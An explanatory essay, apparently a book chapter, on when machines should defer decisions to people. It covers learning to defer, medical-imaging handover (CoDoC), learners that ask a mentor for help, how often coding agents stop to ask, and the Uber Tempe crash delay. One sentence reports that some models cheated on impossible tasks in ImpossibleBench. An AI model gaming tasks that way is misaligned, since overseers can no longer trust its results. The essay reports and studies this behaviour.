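| Type of scan | Scans per day | Machine wrong | Doctor wrong | Gain per review |
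|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30% | 28% | −3 |
| B | 40 | 20% | 4% | 11 |
| C | 60 | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| D | 60 | 2% | 1% | −4 |

The rule hands types B and C to the doctor, which cuts the day's total loss from 2,840 to 2,160, including 500 for the doctor's time. The machine keeps type A, although it makes the most errors there, because the doctor does hardly any better.

If the doctor has time for only 50 reviews, the best choice is to review all 40 type B scans and 10 type C scans, for a total loss of 2,360. A system that handed over the scans it was least sure of would use 40 of the 50 reviews on type A, and the loss would be 2,850, slightly worse than with no reviews. A shortage of reviewers in effect makes each review harder to justify, because it takes the place of another. With time for only 30 reviews, reviewing a type C scan would gain 4 but use up a review that could have gained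 11 on a type B scan.

A developer rarely knows the person's error rate for each kind of case, so researchers train systems on records of the person's decisions, a method called learning to defer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) shows that the older approach of applying a fixed penalty to every rejected case is a special case of this method, and gives the right result if the person's expected loss is the same for every case. In the paper's example, a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment should still make the decision if the doctor is even worse at recognising them. (RadLE's handover index, described earlier, doesn't measure whether the specialist would do better.) In the paper's experiments with partly simulated data, deferring improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system even when the simulated person was biased or inconsistent.

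Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more possible answer, so a classifier for ten kinds of image gets an eleventh output. They prove that the ideal solution under their training loss follows the deferral rule when deferring adds no penalty of its own. When data or model capacity is limited, training the classifier and the deferral option together works better than training the classifier alone, estimating the person's accuracy separately and comparing the two, because the classifier can concentrate on cases the person gets wrong. In one test, a simulated expert was perfect on five of ten image categories and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached an accuracy of 70.1%, against 62.3% for the separate estimates. With the full training set, the advantage averaged only about one point across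 experts of varying skill.

In a more realistic test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a typical annotator by drawing answers from labels people had given. The annotator alone was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3% of the time. The machine handled about half the images itself and got 99.2% of those right, so the larger benefit was less human work.

Handover can also make a system less fair than either of its parts. In a test on abusive tweets, the classifier flagged harmless tweets as abusive about 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. The gap was 3 points for the simulated reviewer, but 45 points when the system handed over cases by comparing the two confidence estimates. This can happen if the reviewer corrects many wrong flags for one group and few for the other. Checking the classifier and the reviewer separately would not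 have revealed the problem.

### Handover in medical imaging

CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, learns when to accept a diagnostic model's reading and when to leave the case to clinicians. On a large set of British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two people read each scan and an arbiter settles disagreements. It missed cancers at the same rate and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

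For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models. With the other two, no choice of cases to hand over could have produced a significant improvement. A deferral system depends on existing differences between the machine's strengths and the clinician's.

Google DeepMind describes these as hypothetical medical settings with de-identified data. The results therefore don't show how doctors behave when they know the machine has declined every scan they see. They might become more careful, or they might find difficult cases harder to judge without easy ones for comparison.

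Later studies report larger savings. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* describes a system for detecting lung cancer that reduced false positives by 11% while needing 93% less clinician work. It also kept its advantage with clinicians whose decisions were not in its training data, which matters because hospital staff change. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and a model was better at early liver fibrosis. When the two were combined, 74% to 92% fewer scans needed a radiologist.

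These figures measure diagnoses on collections of scans, not what happens to patients. *From Tool to Teammate* is a randomised trial, but it compares ways for clinicians and AI to collaborate on diagnosis and doesn't test selective handover. It suggests that poor collaboration between people and AI may be a key limit on AI's use in diagnosis. The natural next step would be a trial that randomly assigns clinics to use a deferral system.

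### Learners that may ask for help

A system in a new environment has no record of past decisions to learn from, so it must decide when to ask as it goes along. In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a framework called "knows what it knows". The learner must be accurate whenever it makes a prediction, but it may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, and it sees the answer each time it does.

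In the simplest version, the learner starts with a list of possible rules, one of which always gives the right answer. It makes a prediction only if all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise asks for the answer. Each reply eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with ten rules needs at most nine questions and never makes an error. The guarantee fails if the correct rule isn't on the list, because the remaining rules can then agree on a wrong answer.

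Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study irreversible errors. Even small risks add up over many steps, so an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. The paper therefore requires the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach that of a mentor, a person it can ask what to do.

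They first prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help at a steady rate forever or, in the worst case, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The requests can become rarer only under two further assumptions. The first is that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations, with a risk that grows at most in proportion to the difference. The second is that the mentor's way of acting is simple enough that an agent could learn it if errors were harmless. The agent can then rely on what it has learned in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones.

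An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds the aim of earning a high reward. The paper proves that, under similar assumptions, an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor in the long run while asking for help less and less often. Learning by trial and error can't guarantee this, because one untried action may lead to permanent success and another to permanent failure, and the agent has no way to tell them apart.

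The long run can be very long, however. The guaranteed average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1 ÷ (2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps and n the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. To halve the shortfall, the agent needs 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. This is a worst-case bound, and a real agent might learn much faster. The theory also assumes that the mentor always replies before the agent has to act, which was not true of the cars waiting in San Francisco.

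### When software agents stop to ask

Software agents are models that carry out tasks by running programs, editing files or sending messages. They can usually wait for a reply more safely than a car can, so the main drawback of asking a question is that it takes up the user's time.

A question is worth asking only if the reply could change what the agent does. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to Alex, and the address book contains two people named Alex. The agent is 80% sure which one the user means. If sending the contract to the wrong person would take 50 minutes to fix, guessing wastes 10 minutes on average, so a question that takes 2 minutes is worthwhile. If the agent is only preparing a draft that the user will check, a wrong name might take 1 minute to fix, and the agent should go ahead without asking.

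*The Yes-Man Syndrome* showed that models don't reliably notice when instructions for a robot are ambiguous. Agents also need a way to stop when a task is impossible. In ImpossibleBench, some models cheated far less when they could flag a task for a person.

Developers have begun to publish data on how often agents stop in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%).

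Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The reasons users gave for interrupting suggest that it also fails to ask some necessary ones. In 32% of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections, and Claude might have avoided some of these by asking first. Claude classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check.

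According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, users must by default approve each command Claude Code runs, each file it edits and each file it reads outside the folder it started in, and they can stop it at any time. New users switched to automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

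Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. That is plausible, but the two figures are separate averages. Some users who approve everything automatically may not be watching at all, and the interruptions may come from other users. People who stay for 750 sessions also probably differ from those who give up early.

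A compromise is to ask for approval only before steps that can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would need 4 approvals instead of 500. The deferral rule supports this approach, because a smaller improvement in accuracy justifies asking when an error would do more harm. However, the agent or its software must recognise irreversible steps, and their share varies widely between tasks. Nearly half of the recorded actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

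### What a fixed delay can do

Some designers build in a fixed-length pause instead of letting the system decide when to pause. The pause is useful if new evidence arrives or a person steps in before it ends. Unlike Wald's test, described earlier, it doesn't depend on how much evidence the system already has.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was on board to take over in an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard, because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The table lists the main events from the investigation by the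 US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 44.7 | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and the system predicts no collision |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The system detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
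| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system sees a bicycle in its path and can no longer steer around it, so the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The delay used up 1.0 of the remaining 1.2 seconds. The system relied on the operator to intervene but didn't alert her when the delay began, so she didn't know she needed to. She had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds and, according to phone records, was streaming a television programme.

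Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. If the car had braked at its automatic limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, a simple calculation gives an impact speed of just under 20 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. In any case, the system was designed not to brake hard if doing so would only make a collision less severe.

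The more serious failure came earlier, when the system made poor use of the almost four and a half seconds of evidence it had before detecting the emergency. Each time it changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road.

The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable, because a system under development will raise false alarms, but it criticised the lack of other safeguards. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and had cut the operators in each car from two to one. After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software recognised the pedestrian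 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

Stock exchanges use fixed pauses to give traders time to think when prices fall sharply. But traders know in advance the limit that triggers a pause. Someone who had planned to sell tomorrow may sell today if a further fall would close the market. Such sales push prices towards the limit, which economists call the magnet effect.

China introduced a version of this rule in January 2016. A move of 5% in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The limits were only 2 percentage points apart, so traders returning from the first pause had a strong reason to sell before the index reached the second limit. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities then withdrew the rule. These few days show that people who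 expect a pause can change their behaviour before it begins, though they can't show how much of the selling the rule caused, because prices were already falling for other reasons.

### Making the person pause

The deferral rule should use the error rate reviewers have in practice, which may be much higher than in a short test. Suppose one approval request in 200 is harmful. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5% of the time, so a high rate of correct decisions doesn't prove that anyone is checking. An employer could test whether reviewers are checking by occasionally inserting requests that a careful reviewer should reject.

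Watching a machine that nearly always works is also difficult. In Tempe, the operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and other operators broke the rules too. In the year before the crash, Uber identified 18 who had violated its phone policy, although it rarely checked the recordings from its in-car cameras. According to the NTSB, Uber later put a second person back in each car and installed a system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. Even when the chime gets drivers to look at the road, they may not think about what they see.

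Designers can require people to think before they accept a machine's advice, an approach called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in 2021 with 199 participants, who chose which ingredients to replace to lower the carbohydrate content of meals. One version made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the AI gave its suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed some.

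Making people answer first seems particularly promising given the experiments on film details described earlier, in which a ready answer led many people to stop admitting they didn't know. A person who has already written "I don't know" at least has to notice that the machine is changing their mind. But Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and that people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more.

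Designers who depend on satisfied users have a reason to leave out steps that make people think through a decision before seeing the machine's proposal, and users who meet these steps too often have a reason to switch them off. In a 500-action task with 4 irreversible actions, users might tolerate such a step before those 4, but are unlikely to tolerate it before all 500.
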